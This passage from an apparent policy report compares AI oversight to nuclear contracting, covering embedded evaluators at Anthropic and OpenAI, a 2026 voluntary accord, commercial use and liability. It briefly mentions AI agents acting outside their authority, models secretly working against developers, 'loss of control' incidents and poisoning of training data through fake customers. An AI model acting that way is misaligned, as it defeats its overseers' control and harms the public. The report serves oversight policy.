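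A government-owned, contractor-operated AI cluster would need federal engineers who could read training code and judge whether the operator needed to send more data out of the building. A few dozen might be enough, but AI developers would want to hire the same people. Federal rules already require an agency that wants to sponsor a new federally funded center to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. The Department of Energy could borrow staff from Oak Ridge and Argonne, who know large computers well but do not train frontier models.

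### Auditors and embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine them without a federal site office. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary agreement. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to do so, work with independent outside auditors and create independent committees to oversee the teams.

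The companies had made limited progress by early December. They met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They said only that they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, gave the reasons for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that checking a finished model just before release is too late, because the model may already have done harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal.

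Anthropic's version is the more generous so far. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those its own risk staff use. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Boero (2026) also reported, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the company has no veto over the findings. Ten days earlier, according to anonymous Reuters sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but it still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it.

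Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits this standard poorly. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

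OpenAI's program started in November with four organizations and narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo has a team of six for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's staff have six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR's first assessment focuses on a single large training run.

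Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It had also fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise.

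Apollo's terms, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also restrict what it can publish. Apollo cannot use what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it fell short of the promised employee-like access.

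| | Federal site office | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Government | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company they audit |
| What they can see | Almost anything at the site | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Selected models, records and employees | Unsettled in early December 2026 |
| What they can publish | Little directly; they report to the department | Their findings, with limited redactions | Their findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Unsettled in early December 2026 |
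| What they can compel | Contract changes, through the contracting officer | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing in law |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if developers give their findings no weight in decisions. An operating contract could fix this by letting the government choose and pay the evaluators, and cut the operator's fee when the evaluators found something serious. The contract could also preserve METR's right to publish its findings. A similar right might have helped at Y-12, where inflated ratings went unchallenged until the break-in. Several companies' AI agents acted outside their authority in 2026, so the contract would also have to make somebody responsible for containing the models, which nuclear contracts never had to do.

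### Commercial use

Most weapons plants had one customer, but Hanford's N Reactor, which started up in 1963, had two. It made plutonium for the government, and from 1966 a group of public utilities used its steam to generate electricity. The arrangement was manageable because the steam could leave the secure area while the plutonium stayed inside. The utilities still depended on decisions about a weapons reactor. The government stopped it for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it, which ended their steam supply.

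At an AI cluster, the model weights would be both the secret and the product. If the developer served customers from its own data centers, it would have to copy the weights there, so keeping the cluster separate would protect only unreleased models and some of the company's methods. It would also make the training run harder to sabotage.

It would also interrupt a cycle that developers rely on. Customers' questions, corrections and preferences become training data for the next model, and jhallard considers this one of the main reasons leading companies stay ahead. A limit on outgoing traffic would not stop this data from coming in, but somebody would have to screen it, since a hostile state could pose as thousands of customers and plant examples meant to corrupt the next model.

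Some use of the models would have to stay inside the cluster. Developers write much of their code with their own newest models, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, requires running the model an enormous number of times. Only service to outside customers could realistically move elsewhere. Between training runs, agencies could use the chips for their own models, which would also help the cluster meet the rule that it must mainly serve government programs.

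### Speed

A developer may change its training software several times in the 30 days an operator has to respond under the standard directives clause. In his notes on government AI, Lockwood writes that few people care if a national supercomputer is late and scientists wait another six to twelve months for a record simulation, whereas AI companies make fortunes on lead times measured in months. He also argues that budget swings of 8 percent drive away the partners and staff the government needs.

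Officials could adapt the clause to the kind of decision. An officer would need the power to order an urgent repair immediately, because an intruder could act during a 30-day wait. For routine purchases, the contract could let the operator go ahead if officials had not answered within, say, a week. The operator would need explicit approval to raise the limit on outgoing data. Naval Reactors could supervise closely without causing long delays partly because its engineers understood the proposals they received, so faster rules would not help much without expert staff to apply them.

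### Who would pay for the harm

A stolen or uncontrolled model could hurt people with no connection to the cluster, and the nuclear indemnity would not cover them. Developers already face lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer considering an operating contract would probably ask the government to cover such claims.

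The usual objection to an indemnity is that a company will take less care to prevent accidents it does not pay for. How much this matters depends on the size of the accident. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million a year, and shareholders who cared only about money would spend no more than that on prevention. If the government covered every loss above $20 billion, the developer's expected loss would fall to $20 million a year. For an accident that caused $10 billion in harm at the same odds, its expected loss would be $10 million a year with or without the indemnity.

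An indemnity that began above a high threshold would therefore preserve the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents. It would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest ones, but that incentive is already too small. Commercial nuclear power has a similar arrangement, in which each reactor owner buys private insurance for the first layer of damage and all owners share the cost of the next. This gives each owner a reason to care how well the others run their plants. Frontier developers could share a layer in the same way, though there are far fewer of them and insurers have no comparable accident record for setting premiums.

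Close supervision could also reduce an operator's liability. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Courts have not decided whether that defense would cover the operator of an AI cluster. If it did, an operator that needed a federal engineer's approval for every technical decision would face less risk from lawsuits, and officials would have to rely more on fee cuts and fines to keep it careful.
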